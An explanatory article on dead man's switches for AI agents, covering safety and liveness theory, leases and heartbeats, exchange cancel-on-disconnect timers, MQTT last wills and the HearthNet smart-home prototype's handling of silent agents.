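# Default actions for AI agents that fall silent: leases, heartbeats and dead man's switches

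## Why something other than the agent must act when it falls silent

A dead man's switch triggers an action when the person or program it monitors falls silent. Trains have long had one that applies the brakes when the driver lets go of a handle or pedal. File servers, exchanges and network equipment apply the same idea to programs. It now matters for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model, tools and accounts to work through a task over many steps. An agent that crashes, hangs or loses its connection cannot clean up after itself, but its operator can specify in advance what should happen and have more dependable infrastructure do it.

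Suppose an AI agent looks after a small trading firm's systems overnight. It locks the file that lists the firm's positions so that no other program can edit it. It sends an exchange an order to buy 500 futures contracts. It also switches the firm's router to a new route for price data, a change it should confirm after testing. At 2:14 a.m. its machine runs out of memory and the process stops. The lock still keeps every other program out of the file, the order can still fill at a price nobody is watching, and the router keeps using an untested route.

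A crashed agent cannot clean up after itself, because a shutdown routine runs only while there is a process to run it. The people who could step in are asleep. The lock service, the exchange and the router are still running, and they could free the file, cancel the order and go back to the old route, respectively. But none of them will do so unprompted, since an order from a crashed agent looks like any other order. The agent here is the holder, the program that holds a resource and must keep proving that it is still there. A lock service, exchange or router that keeps a timer and acts when the holder falls silent is an enforcer.

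### Duties with and without a deadline

The firm's rule obliges a program that takes the lock to give it back. *Event Systems and Access Control*, a 2006 paper, interprets obligations of this kind, as a first approximation, as liveness properties, which require only that something happen eventually. It adds that a real-time deadline would be more natural in some applications. Nobody can say that the agent has failed to return the lock unless there is a deadline, because it could still return the lock later.

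The terms *safety* and *liveness* come from the theory of concurrent programs. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states (a program that ends repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A safety property means that something bad never happens, such as two processes working in the same protected section of code at once. If a run σ is outside a safety property P, then for some number i, no continuation of the first i states of σ is in P. The violation therefore happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later can repair it. A liveness property means that something good eventually happens, such as every request getting an answer. If P is a liveness property, every finite partial run α has a continuation β that puts the whole run αβ in P, so it is never too late to satisfy the property. Alpern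 and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

"The agent must eventually release the lock" is a liveness property. No length of silence violates it, because the agent could still release the lock later. "The agent must release the lock within 60 seconds" is a safety property, as long as the record of the run includes the passing of time. The agent violates it if it still holds the lock at the first clock tick after the sixtieth second. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) makes the same point about access to shared resources. A rule that nobody waits forever is not a safety property, but adding a fixed maximum wait makes it one.

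### Why blocking is not enough

Most security software works by blocking actions, as when a firewall drops a packet or an operating system denies access to a file. Schneider described a class of monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when its next step would break the policy, and he proved that they can enforce only safety properties. One of his examples is a seller who has taken a customer's payment. The monitor can forbid the seller every action except delivery, but it cannot make the seller deliver, and a seller who stops breaks no rule. Nor can such a monitor make a crashed agent act, because all it can do is halt a program, and the agent has already halted.

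The blocking monitor cannot enforce the duty even with a deadline, although the deadline turns the duty into a safety property. To prevent a breach, the monitor would have to stop the clock before the limit passed, and Schneider points out that nothing can stop time. He adds that the rule becomes enforceable if it counts execution steps instead of seconds, because halting the program also halts the count. That version doesn't help when the lock holder crashes, because the holder takes no more steps and so never reaches the limit that would release the lock.

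*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes the argument exact by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. One sample rule bars logins for 3 time units after a failure, which a monitor can enforce by refusing logins until enough ticks have passed. Another rule requires a delivery within 3 time units of each request, which no monitor of this sort can enforce. After a request and three ticks without a delivery, the rule is still unbroken, so the monitor has no grounds to intervene. The fourth tick breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot prevent that tick.

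*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses edit automata, monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others on its behalf. It proves that they can enforce some liveness properties as well as safety properties. However, an edit automaton as the paper defines it acts only when the program attempts an action, so it does nothing if the program stops attempting actions.

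The main technique behind their result is also a poor fit for the overnight agent. The monitor holds actions back while the program runs on as if they had taken effect, then releases them once the sequence so far is legal. This works for a database transaction but, as Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge, not for an action that needs an outside system, such as sending an email and reading the reply. Placing an order on an exchange also needs an outside system. Nor can an edit automaton enforce the rule "every resource that a program opens, it eventually closes" when there is more than one resource, because a program can keep opening the next resource before it closes the last, so that they are never all closed at once.

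When the holder falls silent, the system needs an enforcer that can act even though nothing has happened. Hublet, Lima and colleagues built one in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (2024). Their model divides a system's actions into those the enforcer can suppress, those it can cause and those it can only observe. The enforcer can send a command before any tick of the clock, whether or not the system has sent anything. In their running example, a company must delete a user's data within 30 days of a request. If the request arrives on day 10 and the system has done nothing about it by day 40, the enforcer orders the deletion before the limit passes.

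This works under two conditions. The enforcer must see events in the order they happen, and the interval between ticks must be longer than the time both sides need to process events and exchange messages. The researchers tested their tool, WhyEnf, by replaying a real log of 5,630 events, spread over 515 days, at very high speed. For the deletion rule, the slowest response took 19 milliseconds, at an average of about 600 events per second. The replay involved no live database, so this figure covers the time to decide on a deletion but not the time to carry it out. Still, the decision is clearly fast enough for timeouts of seconds or minutes.

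Duties with no deadline are hard even for this kind of enforcer. To enforce "the company must eventually delete the data that it collects", Hublet and colleagues have to replace it with a stricter rule that sets a number of days. The enforcer may then delete data that the system would have deleted itself a week later. They also proved that only a safety property can have an enforcer that never interferes with a run that would have complied anyway. Any deadline for releasing the lock may therefore cut off a slow agent that was about to release it, and a better enforcer would not remove that risk because the original duty had no deadline.

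The model also requires a system that can carry out the enforcer's commands. A crashed agent cannot do this, so something else must act. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) states that an enforcer can cause data to be erased provided that the system gives it an interface for erasing particular items, for example from a database. A monitor also cannot insert an action if it lacks the secret keys that the action needs. Both points favour giving the job to whoever already keeps the resource. An exchange can cancel an order on its own books without a password from the firm, but a separate watchdog program would need one.

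### Leases, heartbeats and default actions

Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt (2024) describe enforcement mechanisms that deduce the necessary action from the policy, so nobody has to specify it by hand. A dead man's switch is simpler because somebody writes the action down beforehand and a timer triggers it.

The best-known form of timer is the lease, a right to a resource that ends at a set time unless the holder renews it. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed it for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. A workstation that fetches a file receives a lease of, say, 10 seconds, and during that time the server lets nobody change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation becomes unreachable, a program trying to change the file has to wait only until the lease runs out. The lease can end without any message getting through because the server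 and the workstation each time it on their own clocks, which must be reasonably accurate.

A holder that needs more time renews its lease, and each renewal extends the deadline. The signal is often a heartbeat, a message the holder sends at intervals to show that it is still running. The timeout is how long the enforcer waits after the last heartbeat or renewal before it treats the holder as gone. Some systems add a grace period after a lease expires, during which the holder can still renew it. When the timeout passes, the enforcer carries out the default action, which is declared in advance.

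1. Register: the agent asks the lock service for the file and agrees to a timeout of 60 seconds, with release of the lock as the default action.
2. Arm: the lock service grants the lease and starts the timer.
3. Renew: the agent sends a heartbeat every 15 seconds, and each one sets the timer back to 60. If the agent finishes normally, it returns the lock and so disarms the timer.
4. Expire: the agent crashes, the heartbeats stop and the timer runs down.
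5. Act: the lock service releases the lock.
6. Report: the lock service records the release and tells the firm's staff, and also the agent if it ever comes back.

An agent that was only cut off may return and keep writing to a file that now belongs to another program. Some lock services therefore number their leases so that the file store can refuse commands from an earlier holder.

The exchange and the router can follow the same six steps with a different action at the fifth. Four kinds of default action cover most uses:

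- Release frees a resource, such as the file lock, so that another program can take it.
- Cancel withdraws something still pending, such as the part of the order that has not yet filled.
- Revert restores the state before an unconfirmed change, such as the router's old route.
- Notify tells a person or another program that the holder has gone quiet, and changes nothing else.

### What silence can mean

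An enforcer's only evidence is the missing message. Union.ai is a platform that hands computing tasks to workers on its customers' clusters. Its documentation page *Leases* lists the possible causes of a missing message: a broken network, a worker process that has crashed or hung, or a brief restart of Union.ai's own control plane, the part that keeps track of the work. The control plane cannot distinguish between these causes, even though in a restart the fault is on the enforcer's side and nothing is wrong with the holder.

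AI agents make the ambiguity worse because they have many ordinary reasons to be slow, such as waiting for a person's approval or for a model provider that has limited their rate of requests. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard by which agents report their state to a shared server. It notes that a crashed or hung agent looks just like a slow one. Asking the agent does not settle which it is, because a crashed agent cannot answer. The server therefore infers that an agent is unreachable when it misses heartbeats, which are due at an interval the agent itself declares.

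An enforcer that acts on such an inference can go wrong in two ways. In a false trigger, the default action runs while the holder is still working. If the overnight agent has only lost its network connection for two minutes, the exchange cancels a sound order and the lock service gives the file to another program while the agent is still editing it. In a missed trigger, the default action does not run even though the holder has stopped working. The agent's main loop may hang while a separate thread of the same process keeps sending heartbeats, so the agent keeps the lock for as long as that thread runs. A longer timeout makes false triggers rarer but leaves a dead holder's lock and order in place for longer. It also does not help when an agent hangs but keeps sending heartbeats. That case calls for a progress signal, which shows that the work is advancing and not only that the process is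 running.

How much a false trigger matters depends on the action. Union.ai openly accepts the risk. After a grace period, it gives the task to another worker and refuses further reports from the old one, and it says the worst outcome is one action done twice. That is reasonable for a computation that anyone can rerun, but less obviously so for the order on the exchange, where the price may have moved by the time the agent reconnects.

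## Cancelling the orders of a silent trading agent

The overnight agent's order to buy 500 futures contracts is a limit order, an offer to buy at a stated price or better. It stays in the order book, the exchange's list of open offers, until another trader accepts it. Suppose the agent bid $100 per contract and bad news then cuts their value to $97 each. A working agent would lower the bid or withdraw it. The crashed agent's bid stays at $100, so the first trader to act on the news sells the agent 500 contracts for $3 more than each is worth, and the agent loses $1,500. If the news had been good, nobody would have sold at $100 and the order would have gone unfilled. A stale order therefore tends to fill when its owner no longer wants it, which traders call adverse selection.

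Bitvavo's *Cancel on disconnect* gives this danger as the reason for the crypto exchange's own switch. A trader on another crypto exchange, NDAX, estimated the loss in a customer request, *Add cancel on disconnect feature*. If the price rises 1% during a disconnection, other traders buy from the trader's sell orders, which are now 1% too cheap, and the trader loses about $2,000. The trader reported losing several thousand dollars a year this way and so avoided orders above $10,000, which left other customers less to trade against.

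Many exchanges therefore cancel a silent agent's orders by default. Some watch the trader's connection and cancel the orders when it drops or goes quiet, a service known as cancel on disconnect. Others let the trader's program start a countdown, and cancel the orders if the program doesn't extend it before it runs out.

### Kraken's countdown, step by step

The crypto exchange Kraken offers a countdown through a command named CancelAllOrdersAfter. According to Kraken's *Cancel All Orders After X*, it works as follows:

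1. Arm: the agent sends the command with a timeout, say 60 seconds. Kraken replies with the current time and the time at which the countdown will end.
2. Push back: each further call replaces the old deadline. A call at 2:13:30 with a timeout of 60 moves the deadline to 2:14:30.
3. Disarm: a call with a timeout of 0 stops the countdown and leaves the orders alone.
4. Fire: if the countdown ends, Kraken cancels all the client's orders.
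5. Stay off: the timer then remains off until the agent sends a new timeout above zero.

Kraken's *cancel after* specifies that, in the version that works over a standing connection, the countdown runs in the trading engine and covers every order in the account. An agent that resumes trading after losing its connection for two minutes has no protection for its new orders until it arms the timer again, a step that is easy to overlook.

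In 2026 Kraken released a command-line tool, which it describes as experimental, that lets AI agents trade. Kraken's *Your agent can trade now* recommends the command `kraken order cancel-after 60`, which sets a 60-second timer, and calls it "Essential for any agent operating a live account." The tool comes with "skills", written instructions that an agent loads before a task, which are reproduced in Cursor Directory's *Kraken CLI*. Some of them suggest much longer timeouts: 300 seconds for an agent whose orders a person approves, 600 for an autonomous one, and 3,600 for a bot that keeps a ladder of buy and sell orders in the market. The autonomous agent is instructed to refresh the timer "periodically", with no interval given. Longer timeouts suit a language model that may spend minutes on a decision, but at 3,600 seconds a crashed bot's whole ladder can stay in the market unattended for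 an hour.

### How long the orders stay exposed

For ordinary use, Kraken advises a timeout of 60 seconds and a call every 15 to 30 seconds. If an agent calls every 15 seconds and its last successful call reached Kraken at second 0, it can miss the calls at 15 and 30, because the call at 45 still arrives in time. If it misses that one too, the next call is due at 60, just as the countdown ends, and a few milliseconds of network delay decide whether Kraken cancels the orders. With calls every 30 seconds, a single missed call leads to the same situation.

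An agent that calls every *i* seconds under a timeout of *T* seconds can safely miss *k* calls in a row if (*k* + 1) × *i* is less than *T*. With a 60-second timeout, an agent that calls every 29 seconds can safely miss one call, but one that calls every 30 seconds can't miss any. Kraken's *Dead man's switch*, which covers its futures market, advises calling every 15 to 20 seconds, and at 20 the agent can miss one call. An agent that retries a failed call immediately, instead of waiting for the next scheduled one, can tolerate more failed calls than the formula gives.

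Whether the agent calls every 15 or every 30 seconds, the longest exposure is 60 seconds plus the time the last call took to arrive. This happens when the agent crashes just after sending a call. If it crashes just before the next call is due, the timer has 45 seconds left with the 15-second interval and 30 with the 30-second interval. For a crash at a random moment, the average exposures are 52.5 and 45 seconds. Calling more often lets the agent miss more calls before the timer expires, but slightly lengthens the average exposure.

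Polymarket, where people trade shares in the outcomes of events, works on a shorter cycle. Its *Send heartbeat* tells programs to send a heartbeat every 5 seconds and sets a deadline 10 seconds after the last one accepted. Polymarket checks for expired deadlines every 5 seconds and queues an attempt to cancel the program's orders when it finds one, so up to 15 seconds can pass between the last accepted heartbeat and the start of the attempt.

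On its US stock exchanges, Cboe cancels a member's open orders after two heartbeat intervals without a message. Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction* sets the shortest interval at 5 seconds, so the shortest timeout is 10 seconds, and advises members with slow or unreliable connections to choose a longer one. CME Group, which runs large futures exchanges, also waits about two intervals, but it sends a test request after the first. According to CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect*, any message in reply keeps the session alive. If none arrives by the end of the second interval, CME closes the connection and cancels the orders.

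PolySimulator, a practice venue modelled on Polymarket, avoids the race at the deadline by adding a grace period. Its *Heartbeats* page sets this at a quarter of the agent's chosen interval or one second, whichever is longer. An agent that chooses 5 seconds therefore has a deadline of 6.25 seconds, and the page advises sending a heartbeat every 2.5 seconds. If one heartbeat is lost, the next still arrives more than a second before the deadline. PolySimulator checks for expired deadlines about once a second. It rejects intervals above 60 seconds on the ground that a crashed bot would stay exposed for a full minute, though Kraken's standard advice permits that much exposure.

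| Venue and setting | Signal every | Silence before cancellation starts | Missed signals safely tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken, frequent calls | 15 s | 60 s | 2 |
| Kraken, infrequent calls | 30 s | 60 s | 0 |
| Bitvavo, its own example | 15 s | 30 s | 0 |
| Polymarket | 5 s | 10 to 15 s | 0 |
| Cboe, shortest setting | 5 s | 10 s | 0 |
| PolySimulator, 5 s interval | 2.5 s | 6.25 to about 7.25 s | 1 |

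A zero in the last column means that if one signal is missed, the next is due exactly when the timeout ends. How often it arrives in time depends on the connection.

### Where the protection gives out

These figures measure the time until cancellation starts, and the venues promise little about what follows. Polymarket doesn't guarantee when its attempt will happen or whether it will succeed. CME also cancels on a best-efforts basis. Its cancellation fails if it comes during a period before the market opens when nobody can cancel orders, and the customer then has to wait for that period to end. If an order has already filled, CME rejects the cancellation as too late.

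Many trading programs keep a WebSocket open, a standing connection for messages in both directions, and networking software sends keepalive messages to stop it from closing. Polymarket sensibly doesn't count these as heartbeats, since they can continue after the agent hangs. A program that sends one heartbeat and then relies on the open connection will therefore lose its orders seconds later, and one that never sends a heartbeat has no protection. Polymarket also provides no way to disarm the switch. Closing the program leaves the deadline running, so to shut down cleanly, an agent has to cancel its orders and check that they are gone.

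The Polymarket deadline applies to all orders placed with the same API key, the credential a program uses to identify itself. If two agents share a key and one crashes, the other's heartbeats keep the crashed agent's orders in the market, which is a missed trigger. PolySimulator has the opposite fault. It lets each agent register its own heartbeat under a shared key, but when one falls silent, it cancels the orders of all agents using that key. Giving each agent its own key solves both problems.

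On Polymarket's separate market for perpetual futures (futures contracts with no expiry date), *Set Auto-Cancel* allows each account to trigger the switch 10 times per UTC day. After the tenth trigger, Polymarket refuses to arm the switch until the next day, though an agent can always clear a deadline it has already set. Chainstack's developer documentation for the crypto exchange Hyperliquid lists the same quota. An agent on an unreliable connection is most likely to use up its triggers, and it then trades without this protection for the rest of the day. It should treat a refusal to arm the switch as a reason to stop placing orders. On Polymarket, it can check the day's count in advance.

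The enforcer can also fail. If Kraken's trading engine goes down while a timer is armed, Kraken cancels all the client's orders when the engine comes back, even if the agent was working throughout. This is a false trigger for the agent, but a defensible one, because prices on other exchanges may have moved during the outage. Kraken advises clients to disarm the timer before scheduled maintenance, but they can't anticipate an unplanned outage. Cboe warns that it may also cancel all open orders if its system malfunctions, though it expects this to be rare.

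Even an imperfect cancel-on-disconnect switch at the exchange is useful, because it may be the only automatic way to remove orders after a major network failure at the firm. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, recommends that exchanges also give firms a separate channel for viewing and cancelling orders, but its *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024) notes that such a failure may take out that channel as well.

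### What cancelling leaves behind

Cancelling an agent's orders does not close its position, which is what the agent already owns or owes from earlier trades. It can also make the position riskier, because traders often protect a position with a stop-loss, an order to sell if the price falls to a set level. Many venues treat a stop-loss as an ordinary open order, so a switch that cancels all open orders removes it too.

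Kraken's skills for AI agents bring the two together. One has the agent buy bitcoin at $60,000 and place a stop-loss at $57,000 as a separate order. Another has an autonomous agent start every session with `cancel-after`. Suppose an agent has followed both and holds one bitcoin bought at $60,000, with the stop-loss in place. It has also bid $59,000 for a second bitcoin. The agent crashes, and over the next few hours the price slides to $50,000. Leaving out fees, and assuming that the stop-loss sells at exactly $57,000, the result depends on which orders survived:

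| Orders cancelled after the crash | What happens as the price falls | Loss at $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | The bid fills at $59,000 and the stop-loss sells one bitcoin at $57,000 | $12,000 |
| All | The agent keeps its one bitcoin all the way down | $10,000 |
| Only the bid | The stop-loss sells the one bitcoin at $57,000 | $3,000 |

Cancelling every order is better than cancelling none here, but only because of the bid. If the stop-loss had been the agent's only open order, the switch would have increased the loss from $3,000 to $10,000.

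Trades with two halves have a similar weakness. An agent may buy bitcoin and sell bitcoin futures against it, so that a fall in the price costs it nothing overall. If it crashes after the purchase fills but before the futures sale does, the switch cancels the sale and leaves the agent holding bitcoin with no protection against a fall in the price. FIA wants cancel on disconnect to be optional for this reason, since the trader has to judge whether cancelling reduces risk or adds to it. FIA intends its recommendations to apply to AI as well as to older trading technology.

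### Cancelling only some of the orders

The example suggests that the switch should cancel the bid and keep the stop-loss. Developers who use FIX, a standard language for trading messages, have discussed this for years. Prewett's *Behavior on Abnormal Disconnect* lists orders that a trader would probably want to keep through a lost connection, including stop-losses, orders meant for the market's opening or close, and good-till-cancelled orders, which stay open from day to day until someone withdraws them. Prewett pointed out that without a setting for each order, a trader needs two connections, one for orders that should stay open and one for the rest. FIX has a code that marks a single order for cancellation when the connection is lost.

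CME cancels all orders except good-till-cancelled orders and good-till-date orders, which expire on a chosen day. The Toronto Stock Exchange does the same but also keeps orders for the close, according to TMX's *Cancel on Disconnect*. Cboe's futures exchange lets members choose whether to include good-till-cancelled and good-till-date orders in the cancellation, according to the futures edition of Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction*.

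An order's duration is only a rough guide to its purpose. CME's rule cancels a stop-loss entered for one day but keeps a forgotten bid entered as good-till-cancelled. If the overnight agent entered its order for 500 contracts as good-till-cancelled so that it would last into the next day, cancel on disconnect does not remove the order.

On Starbase, a trading gateway of the crypto derivatives exchange Deribit, an agent can tag individual orders for cancellation or opt in a whole session when it logs on. If it opts in the session, it cannot exempt individual orders. Starbase cancels the selected orders as soon as the connection closes, or after about 5 seconds without a heartbeat if the connection stays open. It cancels them even when the agent logs out properly. CME treats a completed logout as deliberate and leaves the orders in place, so an agent written for one exchange may have its orders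 unexpectedly cancelled or left open on the other.

Bitvavo attaches a separate countdown to each group of orders. The agent creates a numbered group with a timeout of at least 10 seconds, then adds that number to each order the countdown should cover. It could put its bids in a group and leave its stop-losses out. Bitvavo limits the number of groups, and its sample error message shows a limit of five. Removing a group leaves its orders open without a countdown, and creating a new group with the same number doesn't restore their countdown.

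The default determines which mistake is easier to make. On Starbase, an agent that forgets to tag an order leaves a stale order in the market, while on Kraken, an armed timer that runs out cancels the stop-loss along with every other order. Having ordinary code apply the tags would be more dependable than asking the language model to remember each time. The code would tag every order that could open or enlarge a position and leave the tag off orders that only reduce one.

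Suppose the exchange cancels an unfilled bid for futures but leaves in place the stop-loss meant to protect the purchase. If the price then falls, the stop-loss sells contracts the agent never bought and opens a short position, a bet that the price will fall further. Kraken's futures market has a "reduce-only" setting that prevents this by letting an order shrink a position but never open one. The setting also helps when an agent has placed both a stop-loss and an order to sell at a profit. The agent is supposed to cancel one when the other fills, but a crashed agent can't, and the remaining order could then open a short position.

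### Where in its loop an agent should renew the timer

A trading agent typically repeats a cycle of reading prices, deciding what to do and placing orders. *Risk Guard* (2026), a hackathon project by the team TwigaDEvs, resets Kraken's timer to 120 seconds at the start of each cycle. It then runs five checks on market conditions and recent losses before Anthropic's model Claude chooses the trade, its size and its stop-loss. The team entered the project in a paper-trading contest, which used simulated orders, so it illustrates a design but doesn't show that the timer worked on real orders after a crash.

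Renewing the timer inside the cycle makes each renewal a simple progress signal. If the agent hangs while it waits for the model, it never reaches the next renewal, and Kraken cancels the orders. Renewing at the start of the cycle also means that the timer is running before the agent places its first order.

Resetting the timer only at the start of a cycle causes trouble when the cycle takes longer than the timeout. Suppose the timeout is 120 seconds and a cycle begins at second 0. At second 120, Kraken cancels the agent's orders, including any stop-loss, and switches the timer off. The model's answer arrives at second 130, and the agent places a new order at 131. If the agent crashes at 132, no timer covers that order, and it can stay open until a person notices. *Risk Guard* falls back on fixed trading rules when Claude is unavailable, which guards against an outage but not necessarily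 against a slow answer.

A crash that repeats is worse. Many operators run a supervisor, a program that restarts an agent whenever it stops. If the agent renews the timer, crashes while reading prices and restarts ten seconds later, it renews the timer again. This can go on all night without Kraken cancelling any orders, even though the agent never completes a cycle.

Moving the renewal to just before the agent places orders fixes both problems. An agent that keeps crashing while it reads prices or decides what to trade no longer renews the timer. New orders also start with the full 120 seconds, even if the previous countdown has run out. The agent should renew the timer in every cycle, even when it decides not to trade, and should place no orders if the renewal fails. It should also check which of its orders still exist, because a countdown that ended during a slow cycle may have cancelled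 the stop-loss on an open position.

Sample code from PolySimulator and from the derivatives exchange Synthetix sends the heartbeat from a separate background timer, so a slow model can't set off a false trigger. This matters for an agent that waits for a person to approve each order. Cursor Directory's copy of the Kraken skills gives such an agent 300 seconds, and a person may easily take longer to answer. However, if the trading code hangs, the timer keeps sending heartbeats and the switch doesn't trigger. To limit that risk, the trading code can record the time at the end of each cycle, and the timer can send a heartbeat only while that record is recent. Time spent waiting for approval needs its own limit, after which the agent withdraws the bids it can no longer reprice and keeps its stop-losses.

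## Announcing that an agent has gone silent

An exchange can cancel a silent agent's orders because it keeps the order book. Other infrastructure may detect the silence but control nothing the agent was using. A message server can detect that the overnight agent has stopped sending, but it can't release the file lock or restore the router's old route, so its default action is to notify others. A false trigger then does little harm, but even after a correct one, the lock, the order and the route stay as they were until somebody acts on the notification.

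### The last will in MQTT

MQTT is a messaging protocol for devices such as sensors, lights and thermostats. Each device connects as a client to a server called a broker. When a client publishes a message under a named topic, the broker forwards it to every client subscribed to that topic. Under the OASIS standard for MQTT 5.0, a client can leave a "Will Message", or last will, with the broker when it connects. The broker publishes this message if the connection ends without the client disconnecting normally.

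Suppose the overnight agent leaves the will "trading agent offline" and sets a keepalive of 60 seconds:

1. Arm: the agent's connection request carries the will, its topic and the keepalive, and the broker stores the will.
2. Renew: every packet from the agent counts as a sign of life. If it has nothing else to send for 60 seconds, it must send a ping.
3. Expire: if the broker receives nothing for one and a half times the keepalive, here 90 seconds, it must close the connection as if the network had failed.
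4. Act: the broker publishes the will to the topic's subscribers.
5. Disarm: if the agent instead sends a normal disconnect message, the broker deletes the will.

The broker often learns of a failure sooner. Briggs's *MQTT 3.1.1 Session Take Over and Will Message Delivery* quotes the previous version of the standard, which also has the broker publish the will when it detects a network error or when the client closes the connection without a disconnect message. If only the agent's process crashes, the operating system normally closes its connections at once. The 90 seconds matter when the whole machine loses power or its network. OASIS describes a keepalive of a few minutes as typical and allows up to 65,535 seconds, or about 18 hours. A keepalive of zero turns the check off, and the broker may then take a long time to notice a machine that has lost power.

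A normal disconnect suppresses the will even if the agent's work is unfinished. If an error handler closes the connection normally, the agent stops halfway through a task and nobody is notified, which is a missed trigger. Version 5 adds a second kind of disconnect message, which the agent can send to have the broker publish the will anyway. An agent that runs out of budget in the middle of a task should use this message.

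Version 5 also lets the client set a grace period between the end of the connection and the announcement. With a 30-second delay, subscribers would learn of a power failure 120 seconds after the agent's last packet, or receive no announcement if the agent reconnected before then. The broker keeps a record of each client's subscriptions and undelivered messages, called a session, and it publishes the will when the delay has passed or the session ends, whichever comes first. By default the session ends as soon as the connection closes, so the delay has no effect unless the client also extends its session.

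Briggs raised a related case that version 3.1.1 left unclear, in which a client reconnects while the broker still treats its old connection as open. Under version 5, the broker closes the old connection and publishes the will, unless the client had both set a delay on the will and extended its session, and now resumes that session. An agent that recovers from a network fault within ten seconds can therefore cause the broker to announce that the agent has gone silent.

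### Who hears the will

The broker sends the will to the clients subscribed at that moment. If the agent marks the will as "retained", the broker also keeps it and sends it to clients that subscribe later, so a newly opened dashboard still shows the agent as offline. When the agent comes back, it has to publish a retained "online" message to replace the retained will.

Other programs must also be set up to receive the announcements. In the home-automation software Home Assistant, the owner can assign a sensor a topic for announcements that the sensor is online or offline. Without such a topic, according to Home Assistant's *MQTT binary sensor*, the software always treats the sensor as available. A dead sensor then looks the same as one with nothing new to report.

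When a working client publishes a message that has no subscribers, the broker may notify it with a return code. The broker publishes a client's will only after that client has gone, so nobody learns if the will had no subscribers. If the broker itself fails, it may delay publishing wills until it restarts, so subscribers should treat the loss of their own connection to the broker as a warning.

The will's content is also fixed when the client connects, and the client can't change it without reconnecting. The overnight agent's will can announce that the agent has gone, but it can't list a lock the agent took an hour after connecting. Whoever receives the announcement needs another record of what the agent was doing.

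### Sorting a silent manager's tasks in HearthNet

HearthNet, a working prototype of a smart home run by AI agents, keeps such a record (Zhan, Li and colleagues, *HearthNet*, 2026). It has four agents, each on its own device. Rupert, the root agent, receives requests from the household and divides them into subtasks. Two managers carry these out. Jeeves controls the lights and speakers, and Darcy operates a phone to reach devices that can be controlled only through their apps. The fourth agent, Dewey, records the others' messages in a Git repository, which keeps every past version of its files. Dewey has no access to the devices.

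A manager needs Rupert's permission for every change to a device. Rupert grants it as a short-lived lease that names the manager, the device, the permitted action and an expiry time. The software in front of the device refuses any command without a valid lease, so a silent manager's permission expires even if nobody reacts to the silence.

Rupert detects failed managers in two ways. If a manager's connection drops unexpectedly, the MQTT broker publishes that manager's last will. Managers also send heartbeats, and Rupert marks a manager as unresponsive after two consecutive missed intervals. The heartbeats cover the case where a manager has hung but its MQTT software keeps the connection alive, so the broker never publishes the will. Zhan and colleagues give a default of 60 seconds but don't say whether this is one interval or both, so Rupert waits either one or two minutes before marking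 a manager as unresponsive.

One request in the team's demonstration was "I'm working from home today." Jeeves adjusted the lights and turned the speaker down, while Darcy used a phone app to turn off the television. Suppose that Darcy's phone dies partway through a routine like this. Rupert reads the Git log and sorts the subtasks into three classes:

- Confirmed: the log shows that the subtask succeeded, and Rupert closes it.
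- In-flight: Rupert sent the subtask out, but the log shows no result. Rupert reissues it only if another working manager has the necessary ability and the current state and policy allow a new lease.
- Blocked: the paper gives no definition, but the natural reading is a subtask that can't go ahead until something else happens.

Subtasks that Rupert can't reissue go into a queue for retries at growing intervals, or to a person for review. No other manager can operate the phone app, so the television subtask would go to one or the other.

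The in-flight class is the difficult one, because a manager reports the result only after it has operated the device. Darcy may have turned the television off and then failed before reporting it. Repeating a command that sets a light to 50% does no harm, but if the app has a single power button, pressing it again turns the television back on. HearthNet's agents load a stored copy of each device's state before they plan an action, which helps only if something updated that copy after Darcy's last press. Reading the state from the television itself would be safer.

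### What the HearthNet tests measured

In live runs with real devices, HearthNet rejected 5 of 5 stale commands, which relied on an outdated version of the household's state, and 5 of 5 expired or invalid leases. It made no false rejections. Five trials can't establish a low failure rate, since a check that failed 45% of the time would still get all five right in about one of every 20 sets of five trials. The result is more believable than the sample size suggests, because the check only compares version identifiers and expiry times, without using a language model's judgement. Coordination, which does rely on models, succeeded in 4 of 5 runs. The other run failed because the phone agent mistook one app icon for another.

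These results cover what happens when a manager comes back and tries to use old permissions. The published table does not report how long Rupert takes to notice a silent manager, how often it raises a false alarm, or how many in-flight subtasks it recovers. The public demo of HearthNet replays a recorded run, and none of its six event types is a missed heartbeat.

Three of the researchers later built a related system, EdgeCitadel. *Poster* (Zhan, Zhang and Haddadi, 2026) lists heartbeat detection among its results, but describes the outcome only as "Correct". The test ran on a single machine, and the paper reports neither a detection time nor an error rate.

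Another weakness of HearthNet's layout is that Rupert and the MQTT broker run on the same Mac mini. If that computer stops, the broker can't publish any wills, Rupert can't receive them, and the managers can't get new leases. The devices stay as they are, which is tolerable for lights and speakers, but the paper describes no second watcher that would alert the household.

### Unreachable agents and stale records

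In HearthNet, the agent that learns of a failure also handles it. The Agent Status Protocol from Gosmar and colleagues separates these two jobs. Its status server sends status information to observers, such as dashboards, alerting services and other agents. The protocol is a first draft dated October 2026, and no standards body has endorsed it.

Each agent declares a heartbeat interval of between 1 and 300 seconds. If the server receives nothing from the agent for 2.5 intervals, it must mark the agent as unreachable and notify the observers. In the draft's example, an agent with a 10-second interval sends its last message at 17:01:39, and the server marks it unreachable at 17:02:04. An agent with the maximum interval could be silent for twelve and a half minutes before the server marked it unreachable. The timeout leaves room for one lost heartbeat and some network delay. On exchanges with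 a timeout of exactly two intervals, the heartbeat after a lost one is due just as the timeout expires, so a small delay can trigger it. Only the agent's own messages reset the countdown, not another program's reports about it.

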